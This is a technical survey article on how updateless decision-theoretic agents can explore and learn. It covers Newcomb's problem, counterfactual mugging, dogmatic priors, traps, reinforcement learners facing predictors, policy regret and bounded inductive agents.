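# How updateless agents can explore and learn: the main designs and what they guarantee

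## Choosing a policy from a prior, and why learning becomes a problem

In standard decision theory, an agent holds probabilities over the ways the world might be, revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and at each step takes the act with the highest expected value under the revised probabilities. In updateless decision theory, the agent instead uses its prior, the probabilities it holds before observing anything, to choose a policy, which is a rule that fixes its action for every observation it might make. It then takes whatever action the policy assigns to what it observes, without reconsidering the policy.

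Wei Dai proposed the idea in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a formula. Let f be a policy, E a possible course of events, U(E) the value of those events, and M(f, E) the probability that events go that way if the agent implements f. Before any input arrives, the agent computes

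EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E,

for every f, and keeps the policy f* with the highest total. On receiving an input X it returns f*(X), with nothing further to calculate. (Dai's first version picked an output only for the input at hand, though still without updating. McAllister cites a later post in which Dai moved to whole policies.)

Learning normally means changing one's plans in response to what one has seen, so it is not obvious how an updateless agent, which chooses its policy from its prior, could learn anything.

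### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor called Omega sets two boxes in front of the agent. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that it would take both. Omega fills the boxes and leaves before the agent chooses.

The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends two-boxing on this ground even when both boxes are transparent, while conceding that most two-boxers leave with $1,000 and almost all one-boxers leave with a million. Comparing whole policies favors one-boxing. Omega fills the opaque box only for an agent with a one-boxing policy, so that policy is worth $1,000,000 and the two-boxing policy is worth $1,000.

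Omega's predictions need not be very accurate. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that one-boxers can expect more than two-boxers exactly when the probability that Omega predicts two-boxing is higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Here that ratio is one in a thousand, so a predictor equally accurate about both kinds of agent must be right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

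Counterfactual mugging is harder to accept. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in a March 2009 post of the same name. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. (Dai's version matches this one; Nesov's swaps heads and tails.) Suppose the coin has come up heads. Paying now loses the agent $100 and brings nothing in return.

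Agents that follow causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, refuse. So do agents that follow evidential decision theory, which counts whatever an act is evidence for, since they have already seen the coin. Both would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them before the toss, as *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, points out. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The updateless agent therefore picks the paying policy, sees heads, and hands over the money. Again a perfect predictor is unnecessary. If a policy of paying raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by d, it beats refusing by 5,000d − 50 dollars, so a margin of just over one percentage point is enough. (That is for a single encounter. With repetition even a causal decision theorist seems to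 have a reason to pay, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, because paying now improves the odds of $10,000 in the next round.)

The agent earns the $4,950 because seeing heads does not change its decision. This could be a problem for learning, because an agent that never changed its behavior in response to observations would be useless.

### What a policy chosen from a prior already explores

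The worry is partly mistaken, because a policy maps observations to actions and can therefore prescribe different actions after different observations. Where evidence is useful, the best policy will do so. In Dai's example, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent must state its probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score. The policy with the highest average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the fraction of red balls among those left: 1/2 at first, 4/9 if the first ball was red, 3/8 if the first two were. Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities, although the agent only chose a policy and never updated.

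The same goes for exploration, that is, taking an option that does not look best in order to learn what it leads to. Suppose the agent has T rounds and two levers. The safe lever pays 0.5 every round. The uncertain lever either pays 1 every round, to which the prior gives probability q, or pays 0 every round. One pull settles which. Only two policies are worth comparing. The agent can leave the uncertain lever alone and collect T/2. Or it can pull the uncertain lever first, stay with it if it pays, and go back to the safe lever if it does not, which is worth

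qT + (1 − q)(T − 1)/2.

The trial is the better policy exactly when q exceeds 1/(T + 1). Postponing the trial never helps, because it leaves fewer rounds in which to use a good result.

With T = 10 the threshold is 1/11, about 0.09. At q = 0.2 the trial policy is worth 5.6 and the safe lever 5, so the updateless agent explores without being instructed to. At q = 0.05 the trial policy is worth only 4.775, so the agent pulls the safe lever ten times and receives 0.5 each time. It would receive the same payoffs whatever the other lever pays, so q stays at 0.05. If the uncertain lever would in fact have paid 1 every round, the agent has earned 5 when it could have earned 10.

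The agent did nothing wrong by its own prior, which gave the truth so little weight that no trial looked worthwhile. This is the first of the two difficulties that designers of learning updateless agents face. More time helps here. With T = 100, the threshold drops below 0.01, so the same q = 0.05 justifies a trial, with an expected total reward of about 52 compared with 50 without one. But theorists of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) had already shown that more time doesn't always help.

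### Bayesian agents that never learn to act well

Their results concern Bayesian agents that update, but they also apply to updateless agents as long as outcomes depend only on what the agent does and not on predictions of what it does. In that case, the policy that looks best under the prior behaves the same way as an agent that updates and replans at every step.

The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a sufficiently unlucky prior can make AIXI stick to nearly any behavior. The proof starts with any computable policy π and any ordinary prior of the AIXI kind. It adds an environment that matches the ordinary prior's predictions as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs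 from it. A new prior puts weight ½ on this punishing environment and weight ε/2 on the ordinary prior, where ε is small. While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, so no observation shifts weight between them, and the punishing environment keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε). With rewards between 0 and 1, departing from π is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so the agent keeps to π whenever the expected reward from following it exceeds ε.

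Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It gives every computable environment some positive weight, but the agent never gathers the evidence that would lead it to change its policy.

That prior is rigged, but an earlier theorem by Laurent Orseau does not need a rigged prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) restates it: for any prior that covers all computable environments, whatever its weights, there is some environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent (the one that maximizes expected reward under its prior) falls short of the best achievable value by ½ at every step from some point on. The agent eventually decides that further exploration would probably lose more reward than it gains. If better rewards become available elsewhere after that, the agent misses them.

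The remedy in this literature is to explore more than would be optimal under the prior. In Thompson sampling, the best-known method, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then draws again. In the lever example with q = 0.05 and a fresh draw every round, such an agent would have about a 40 percent chance of trying the uncertain lever at least once in its ten rounds. Leike proved that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling, measured against the best that can still be achieved, goes to zero in every environment to which the prior gives positive weight. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, extended this to several agents learning about one another. If all of them use Thompson sampling over a suitable class of environments, their play converges to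 an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain much by changing its strategy alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still identifies the same problem and proposes the same remedy.

Thompson sampling can lose reward by exploring, though. Leike describes a row of levers in which the first gives a reward of just under 1, exactly one of the n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the first lever forever and loses almost nothing, while Thompson sampling tries n/2 worthless levers on average before it finds the best. An agent that maximizes expected value under its prior has, by construction, no reason to accept that loss. At q = 0.05, every policy that ever pulls the uncertain lever, including Thompson sampling, scores below 5, so an updateless agent that uses Thompson sampling is no longer choosing the best policy by its prior.

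### Regret, learnable classes and traps

Theorists judge how well an agent learns by comparing it with one that knew the true environment from the start. Regret is the reward the best policy for that environment would have received minus the reward the agent received. A set of hypotheses is a learnable class if a single family of policies, with one policy for each horizon length, makes average regret per round approach zero under every hypothesis in the set as the horizon grows.

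The two lever worlds form a learnable class. Pulling the uncertain lever first, then sticking with the better lever, has zero regret if the uncertain lever pays 1 and a regret of 0.5 if it pays 0. This total doesn't grow with the length of the game, so regret per round falls toward zero. Never trying the uncertain lever has a regret of T/2 over T rounds in the world where it pays 1, so regret per round stays at 0.5. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that the class of all bandits, meaning environments where the outcome of each round depends only on that round's action, is also learnable. The proof uses a policy that plays the action with the best average so far and tries the others with a frequency that falls toward zero.

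A standard example due to Hutter uses two possible worlds to show how learning can fail. In the first, going left on the first move leads to heaven (reward 1 forever) and going right leads to hell (reward 0 forever). In the second, the directions are swapped. An agent that goes left has zero regret over m rounds in the first world and a regret of m in the second. Randomizing doesn't help. If the agent goes left with probability p, its regret per round is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These always sum to 1, so the pair of worlds is not learnable. The wrong first move is an example of a trap, which is an action whose bad consequences the agent cannot undo, so exploring it may be fatal. The agent does discover which world it is in after one step, but too late to use that knowledge.

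Choosing a policy from a prior works better for classes without this problem. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* shows that Bayes-optimal policies learn any learnable countable class, provided that the prior gives every member of the class positive probability. In the lever example, this happens because the threshold 1/(T + 1) falls below any fixed q once the game is long enough.

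That post calls such a prior "non-dogmatic", which is confusing because Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also satisfies the condition. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to learnable classes. The class of all computable environments is not learnable because it contains heaven and hell in every arrangement. AIXI keeps to its policy to avoid traps. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein explain the failure of Bayes-optimal agents in the same way: where one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, the agent avoids the actions it would need to try to learn.

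Traps also limit what Thompson sampling achieves. Leike's convergence result compares the agent with the best it can still do *from its current position*. An agent already in hell meets this standard because no policy could do better from there. To prove low regret as well, Leike has to assume that the environment is recoverable, which roughly means that switching late to the best policy still regains most of the value. He also needs some conditions on how the agent discounts future reward. How an agent should act when its world may contain traps is an open problem, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers it a serious one because the real world contains death.

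Learning can also fail because the true environment is not in the class the agent considers. The same post describes an agent that considers only bandits and has two actions, one always worse than the other. Its policy is to take the worse action as long as its observations alternate in a fixed pattern, and to switch permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, so the agent has very low regret across the whole class. In a world where the pattern never breaks, it takes the worse action forever. The example is contrived, as the post acknowledges, but it shows that low regret on every hypothesis in the class guarantees nothing outside it. Some possible environments must be outside the class, because an agent cannot in general hold a complete model of a world that contains something as complex as itself, such as a predictor that simulates the agent.

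### When exploring changes the prediction

All the results so far treat an environment as a function that takes the history and the agent's latest action and returns probabilities for the next observation. No function of that form describes counterfactual mugging, because what Omega pays on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads, which isn't in the history of a tails round. Problems whose outcomes depend on the agent's policy, or on a prediction of it, and not only on the agent's actions are called Newcomb-like. They cause the second difficulty, because being an agent that explores can change what there is to find. Pulling a lever, by contrast, loses at most one round's reward and doesn't change the lever.

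*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) models a predictor that makes the cost of exploring easy to compute. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which one-boxes with probability p, and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where α is its accuracy. If α is 1, it predicts one-boxing with probability p. With the usual prizes, an agent that always one-boxes then gets $1,000,000. An agent that explores by two-boxing 1 percent of the time finds the opaque box full only 99 percent of the time. On average, it gains $10 from the transparent box and loses $10,000 from the opaque one, for an expected total of $990,010. Most of that loss comes from times when the agent one-boxed as usual and found the box empty.

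Exploring also doesn't show the agent what a policy of two-boxing earns. When the agent occasionally two-boxes, Omega has usually filled the opaque box, because the agent's policy is to one-box nearly every time. The agent therefore usually gets $1,001,000, whereas a committed two-boxer gets $1,000. To observe what a policy of two-boxing earns, the agent would have to adopt it. The problem is worse in counterfactual mugging, because nothing the agent tries after heads can show it what Omega would have done after tails.

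### Uncertainty about mathematics, and logical inductors

The prior has to cover mathematics as well as the empirical questions discussed so far, about coins, levers and the way to heaven. For example, whether Omega's program will output "pays" when it runs on the agent's own source code is a question about what a computation returns, and an agent with limited time may be unable to prove the answer. Dai's proposal assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for such questions, and he called the problem of building one open.

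Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of doubt, because it requires probability 1 for every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out. A logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, relaxes this requirement. It is an algorithm that runs a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. For each statement, such as "the millionth digit of π is even", the market has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are programs that buy and sell by any efficiently computable rule. At each step, the algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The market state at n, written P_n, is the set of probabilities the market gives after n steps.

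Prices set in this way come to reflect any pattern that an efficient program could detect, because otherwise a trader using that pattern would keep making money, which the algorithm rules out. So the prices of provable statements tend to 1 and those of refutable statements to 0. If a series of statements follows a rule, the market can come to price them correctly well before anyone has proved each one. Where no efficient program finds a pattern, prices settle near the observed frequencies, such as about one in ten for each possible value of a far-off digit of π.

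An updateless agent can use an early market state as its prior. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the parity of that millionth digit. An early P_n gives each parity a probability of about ½, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. A late P_n puts nearly all its probability on the correct parity, and if that is the parity on which Omega asks for money, then by this P_n the paying policy just loses $100. Using an early state keeps the benefit of being updateless, but the agent then relies on a market that has not yet learned much about anything else, including how good the available policies are.

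Logical inductors also have the problem of the untried lever. An agent can choose between actions by using the market's probability for each outcome given each action. In effect, traders bet on the outcome, and the bet is cancelled if the agent does something else. If the agent never takes the action, nobody loses money on such a bet, however wrong it was, so a price that makes the action look terrible can persist. The agent then has reason to keep avoiding the action, unless some rule forces it to try.

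## Ordinary reward learners facing a predictor

The simplest agents with such a rule are reinforcement learners that estimate how much reward each action brings. They usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try another at random. They are not updateless, and they have no prior over possible worlds and no model of Omega. They are a useful baseline because this kind of trial and error finds the best action with ordinary levers.

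*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what ordinary reward learners do when rewards depend on a prediction of their policy.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward function, and a discount factor for future reward. The transition and reward functions take the current state and action as inputs. Bell and colleagues add the policy π as a further input, where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and call the result a Newcomb-like decision process.

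Their example is a self-driving car. In a trial where other drivers can't tell whether today's car is careful or aggressive, careful driving earns more reward than aggressive driving. Once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, and careful driving earns less than it did in the trial.

Most of the results concern continuous processes, where a small change in the policy's probabilities has only a small effect on what happens. Bell and colleagues think this is realistic because a predictor that cannot read an agent's exact probabilities from its code can still estimate them by running the code many times.

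The analysis assumes two things about the learner. First, it is greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability that it takes an action with the highest estimated reward approaches 1. Second, its estimates are accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges to some π, the estimate for each action approaches the reward that the action brings *while the policy is π*. Standard update rules such as Q-learning and SARSA satisfy the second assumption in continuous processes, as long as the agent tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates.

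Under these assumptions, the learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that uses only actions that look best given that Omega has predicted that policy. Suppose the learner settled on a policy π, but some other action gave a higher reward under π. Because the learner keeps trying that action, it would learn that the reward is higher and move away from π. Every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy, but that policy is not guaranteed to be good.

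A ratifiable policy can be far worse than the best policy. In another example from the paper, an agent chooses between two actions and takes the first with probability p. The first action gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − ½)², and the second gives −100(p − ½)². The best policy is p = 0.505, which has an expected reward of about 0.50. But the first action gives exactly 1 more than the second at every p, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which gives a reward of −24.

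(If the learner stops exploring, a weaker condition applies: the actions it still takes must all pay the same. Every policy that never randomizes passes this test, including one-boxing forever. Such a learner keeps its million only because it no longer checks what two-boxing pays.)

### Two versions of repeated Newcomb

Suppose Omega knows only the probability p with which the learner one-boxes, and fills the opaque box with probability p each round. One-boxing then earns $1,000,000p on average, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. At p = 0.9 the learner compares $900,000 with $901,000 and shifts toward two-boxing. At p = 0.5 it compares $500,000 with $501,000 and shifts further. Both averages keep falling, but the $1,000 difference stays the same, so the learner can't tell from the comparison that the shift is reducing its earnings. It ends up always two-boxing, which is the only ratifiable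 policy, and earns $1,000 a round.

Ordinary reward learners also end up two-boxing against the imperfect predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, because two-boxing stays ahead of one-boxing by the value of the smaller prize at every level of accuracy.

The theorem restricts where a policy can settle, but it doesn't prove that the policy settles. Suppose a learner averages all the rewards it has received from each action and one-boxes 99 percent of the time. Leaving chance aside, one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000. After two-boxing 10,000 times, the learner acts on this difference and starts to two-box 99 percent of the time. The box is now nearly always empty, so two-boxing brings in about $11,000 a round, and each time the learner two-boxes, the long-run average for that action falls by roughly $98.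 After about ten rounds, that average is below the one for one-boxing, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. Its policy never converges, which is consistent with the theorem, yet it earns close to $990,000 a round. Earnings slide to $1,000 a round for learners whose estimates keep up with their policy, either because the policy changes slowly or because they forget old rewards quickly.

In the other version of the problem, Omega foresees the learner's actual act, even in exploratory rounds. The learner therefore finds $1,000,000 whenever it one-boxes and $1,000 whenever it two-boxes, and after a couple of trials it learns to one-box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, since the reward depends only on what the agent does. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that repeating whatever has worked well amounts to evidential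 decision theory, which one-boxes here. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), unmodified learners also came to take the action with the highest expected utility in a form of Newcomb's problem.

This is why some sources say that nearly any reinforcement learner one-boxes, while others say that reinforcement learners two-box. The two claims usually assume different Omegas, one that can foresee the random draw that decides between the actions and one that can foresee only the odds. Bell and colleagues consider the second kind more realistic for AI systems, because these can at least act pseudo-randomly and anyone with their source code can work out the probabilities. That seems right as long as the random number generator's seed stays secret, since a predictor with both the code and the seed could compute the action itself.

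### Learners that never settle

Some problems have a ratifiable policy that the learner cannot reach. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits in either Damascus or Aleppo. The agent gets 10 if it goes to the other city and 0 if it meets him. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability ½, which gives an average of 5.

An ε-greedy learner explores with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it always strongly favors one city and cannot converge to an even mix. With ε = 0.01 it earns about 0.2 a round whichever city it favors. Switching between the cities over time doesn't help, because Death knows which one it favors now.

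A softmax learner does better. It is more likely to choose actions with higher estimates, and lowering its temperature strengthens that preference. Bell and colleagues tested it on an uneven version of the problem, where meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7. They set the temperature in round n to n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling, and simulated 5,000 rounds, with at least 20,000 runs for each value of α. A run counted as a success if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5, compared with the 5 it would earn by always going there. The learner succeeded reliably when it cooled slowly enough, and the curve of success against α repeatedly showed a kink at 0.5.

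Slow cooling doesn't always make a softmax learner converge. In the Repellor Problem, constructed by Bell and colleagues, there are three actions and the only ratifiable policy is an even mix of them, but the rewards near that mix push the learner away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

They suspect the same of a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent whose probability of playing each move matches the agent's. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. They have no proof, but in five simulated runs an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 switched between the three moves in longer and longer cycles, and five runs of a softmax learner also supported the conjecture.

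The learner does better in this game by failing to converge. The only ratifiable policy is again the even mix, which loses 3 a round on average. Always playing rock would draw every round, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would do better whenever rock is predicted. The ε-greedy learner plays its current favorite 99 percent of the time, so it mostly draws and loses only about 0.09 a round as it cycles. In Death in Damascus, the same cycling lost it nearly all the available reward, so convergence alone is a poor guide to how well a learner does.

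Bell and colleagues also study the long-run behavior of learners whose policies do not converge. For problems with a single state, they show that if the frequencies of the actions settle, all actions that keep a positive share must be equally good *as permanent policies*. In repeated Newcomb, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 as a permanent policy and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so a learner with settled frequencies and vanishing exploration must take one of the two actions almost always, though the result does not determine which one.

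### Three standards of success

Whether two-boxing for $1,000 a round counts as a failure of learning depends on what the agent's earnings are compared with. The usual measure in this literature is external regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned if every prediction had stayed the same. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) instead proposed policy regret, which is how much more the best policy would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start and the predictions had changed accordingly.

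Let u_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the reward in round t after the actions x₁ to x_t. For a fixed alternative action y, the two measures are

external regret = max over y of Σ [u_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y) − u_t(x₁, …, x_t)],

policy regret = max over y of Σ [u_t(y, …, y) − u_t(x₁, …, x_t)].

External regret and policy regret differ only in the first term, where external regret keeps the agent's real history and swaps in y for the present round, while policy regret replaces the whole history. With an Omega that knows p, the alternatives are policies rather than single acts, but the same distinction applies. The two pure policies then score as follows.

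| Policy | Earned per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 | No |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $0 | $999,000 | Yes |

External regret and ratifiability both favor the policy that earns a thousandth as much. (If Omega foresees the act itself, one-boxing becomes ratifiable, because a deviation to two-boxing would find the box empty. One-boxing still has an external regret of $1,000 a round if the predictions stay fixed.)

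Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can achieve low external regret either by earning more or by making the alternatives earn less. Two-boxing makes the alternative earn less, because it keeps the opaque box empty, so one-boxing would have earned nothing. Some philosophers defend ratifiability as a requirement of rational choice, and Bell and colleagues describe the debate as ongoing. For an agent that wants the money, policy regret is the relevant standard. It is also the closest to updateless choice, since it compares whole policies together with the predictions they bring about.

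The conflict also arises outside Newcomb's problem. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that there are opponents against whom any sequence of play with low external regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. A simple example is an Omega that fills the box exactly when the learner one-boxed in the previous round. The learner incurs $1,000 of external regret every round it one-boxes, so low external regret requires almost never one-boxing, while low policy regret requires almost always one-boxing. The paper also shows that a player can keep both kinds of regret low when each side uses a stable learning algorithm with low external regret, as a self-interested opponent might. This result doesn't help against Omega, which has no payoff of its own to learn about.

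### Trying out whole policies

The remedy is to estimate the value of policies instead of actions. The agent treats each policy as an arm of a bandit problem, follows it for an entire episode, and records the total reward. In Newcomb's problem, the policies are "always one-box" and "always two-box". If Omega responds to the policy in use, the first earns $1,000,000 a round and the second earns $1,000, so any decent bandit algorithm will soon choose the first policy most of the time.

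Omega has to respond to the policy that the agent is currently trying out. Suppose instead that the agent picks one of the two policies at random each round and Omega knows only the odds of that choice. Then picking a policy is no different from picking an act, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead again.

To handle an opponent that responds late, Arora and colleagues make the learner repeat each choice for a batch of rounds. An ordinary bandit algorithm picks the action for each batch and receives only the average reward. Suppose Omega fills the box exactly when the learner one-boxed ten rounds earlier, and each batch lasts 1,000 rounds. A learner that switches to one-boxing finds ten empty boxes and then 990 full ones, for an average of $990,000. A learner that switches to two-boxing finds ten full boxes and then 990 empty ones, for an average of $11,000. The batch averages therefore favor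 one-boxing, although two-boxing would always have looked $1,000 better if judged round by round.

For an opponent that remembers the last m rounds, they prove that the policy regret over T rounds is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where τ is the batch length (longer than m), R(J) is the algorithm's external regret over J rounds, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The middle term is the price of the first m rounds in each batch, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous choice. Longer batches make that term smaller, but they leave the algorithm fewer batches to learn from. For a standard bandit algorithm the best compromise is a batch length of order T^(1/3), which gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3), so regret per round goes to zero. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues cite a later proof that no bandit algorithm can improve on this order in general.

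With unlimited memory, all guarantees disappear. The opponent can pick an action that the learner is likely to take in round one and punish it forever after if it does. This is Hutter's heaven and hell again, and the learner's *external* regret against this opponent is zero. Any design for Newcomb-like problems therefore needs either a restriction on the predictor or some other standard. (Bounded inductive agents replace regret with a different criterion, and infra-Bayesian agents measure it against sets of distributions.)

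Policy regret also depends on the alternatives against which the agent is compared. The definition above considers only a fixed action, whereas *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) allows strategies that change over time and react to the opponent. Adding strategies to the comparison makes the standard harder to meet, and so does letting the agent try more policies.

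The number of levers grows very quickly with the number of situations the agent may face. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies repeated episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, against an opponent that responds to the learner's current policy by a fixed rule. Treating every policy as a lever gives a policy regret of order H√(TN) after T episodes, where N is the number of policies. If the learner considers every deterministic policy, N is A^(HS). With two actions, ten states and ten steps, that is 2^100, or about 10^30. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for any number of episodes an agent could realistically complete.

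No algorithm can fix this in general. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that some opponents force a policy regret of at least the order of T or N, whichever is smaller. If the opponent's response to one policy reveals nothing about its response to another, even when the two policies differ in only one state, the learner has to try essentially every policy.

Learning becomes much easier if similar policies get similar responses. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call an opponent consistent if its behavior in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's policy does in that state and step. The learner then has to estimate at most HSA responses, or 200 in the example instead of 10^30, and its policy regret grows only as √T. They argue that self-interested opponents would behave this way. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, gets the same √T growth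 when neither side sees the full state, provided the opponent's response changes smoothly with the learner's policy as it appears from the opponent's side. The algorithm in that paper commits to one promising policy at a time and drops it as soon as the data contradict the model that made it look promising.

Neither condition covers the Omega of counterfactual mugging, where two policies can behave identically after tails and yet one gets $10,000 and the other gets nothing. If the only policies are "pay" and "refuse", the learner can still discover that paying is better by trying both for a few dozen episodes. But if there are many observations, and Omega may make the payoff after any one of them depend on what the agent does after any other, the learner again has to test policies one by one.

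## Bounded inductive agents: testing what promises more

An agent can know its policy regret only if it knows what the policies it didn't follow would have earned. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard that uses only the rewards the agent actually receives. Roughly, the agent must keep testing any strategy that promises more than the agent expects to earn, and may ignore the strategy only if it keeps earning less than it promised.

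"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" is meant for agents that cannot work out every mathematical fact that matters to them. Suppose one option pays the 10^100th binary digit of π and another pays 0.6. Bayesian decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit. Assuming that an agent knows all such facts also leads to contradictions when payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. In the paper's Simplified Adversarial Offer, option a₀ pays ½, and option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this very problem and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose a₀ would see that a₁ pays 1 and switch, but if it knew it would choose a₁, it would see that a₁ pays 0 and switch back.

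### Estimates and promises

In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. Options it doesn't pick have no defined reward. The options can differ from round to round and can depend on earlier choices, but the agent tries to maximize only the current round's reward. Along with its choice, it outputs an estimate e_t of the reward it will get.

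A hypothesis has the same form, recommending an option and promising a reward h_t in each round. The agent considers a fixed class of hypotheses, typically all that a program can compute within a given time limit. The agent is a bounded inductive agent ("boundedly rational inductive agent" in the paper) if it meets two conditions.

- **No overestimation.** The average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds must have a limit of at most zero as T grows, or at least stay below any positive number from some point on.
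- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than e_t in infinitely many rounds, there must be a set M of test rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of r_t − h_t over the test rounds so far, must fall to minus infinity along the rounds in which it promises more.

The ban on overestimation is weak on its own, since an agent that always estimates 0 satisfies it whatever it chooses. Coverage rules out such an agent if some hypothesis correctly promises more than 0. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the hypothesis "take a₀, promise ½" is always exactly right, so its record stays at 0 and the agent may estimate less than ½ only finitely often. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then earn ½ on average. Taking a₁ always earns 0, so the agent takes a₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds, without needing to know what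 a₁ would have paid.

Coverage also makes the agent test the untried lever. An agent that has settled on the safe lever expects 0.5, so it has to keep testing a hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the other lever, however improbable a prior would make that hypothesis.

Comparing strategies by their average rewards is simpler but can mislead, because the agent may test them on different problems. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an agent that picks a number from a list and receives it as a reward. If the agent tests "pick the largest" mostly on lists with nothing above ½, and tests a worse rule on lists with higher numbers, the worse rule can have the higher average. Promises adjust for this, because a hypothesis can promise little when the numbers on the list are low.

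### The auction

The paper constructs such an agent using an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some wealth in a virtual currency and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose the safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the other lever gives 0.2. An accurate hypothesis recommends the safe lever and promises 0.5, while an inflated one recommends the other lever and promises 0.9. Both start with wealth 1. In round one the inflated hypothesis wins, pays 0.9 and gets back 0.2, which leaves it with 0.3. In round two it can bid only 0.3, so the accurate hypothesis wins with a bid of 0.5, gets 0.5 back, and keeps winning.

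Under these rules alone, a good hypothesis that had early bad luck could be shut out forever. The auction therefore also pays every hypothesis a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) to hypothesis number i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the average paid out per round goes to zero. If the inflated hypothesis is number 2, its allowance lets it win again whenever its wealth passes 0.5. Each of these later wins costs it about 0.3, and the round number has to grow roughly 3.3-fold before it can afford another. In a million rounds it wins about a dozen times.

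The auction provably meets both conditions. Total wealth equals all allowances so far plus all rewards minus all winning bids. No hypothesis that has won an auction ever has negative wealth, so the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, and its average per round goes to zero. For coverage, a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have too little wealth to win. Since its allowance adds up to infinity, it can be short of wealth infinitely often only if it has lost an unlimited amount in tests.

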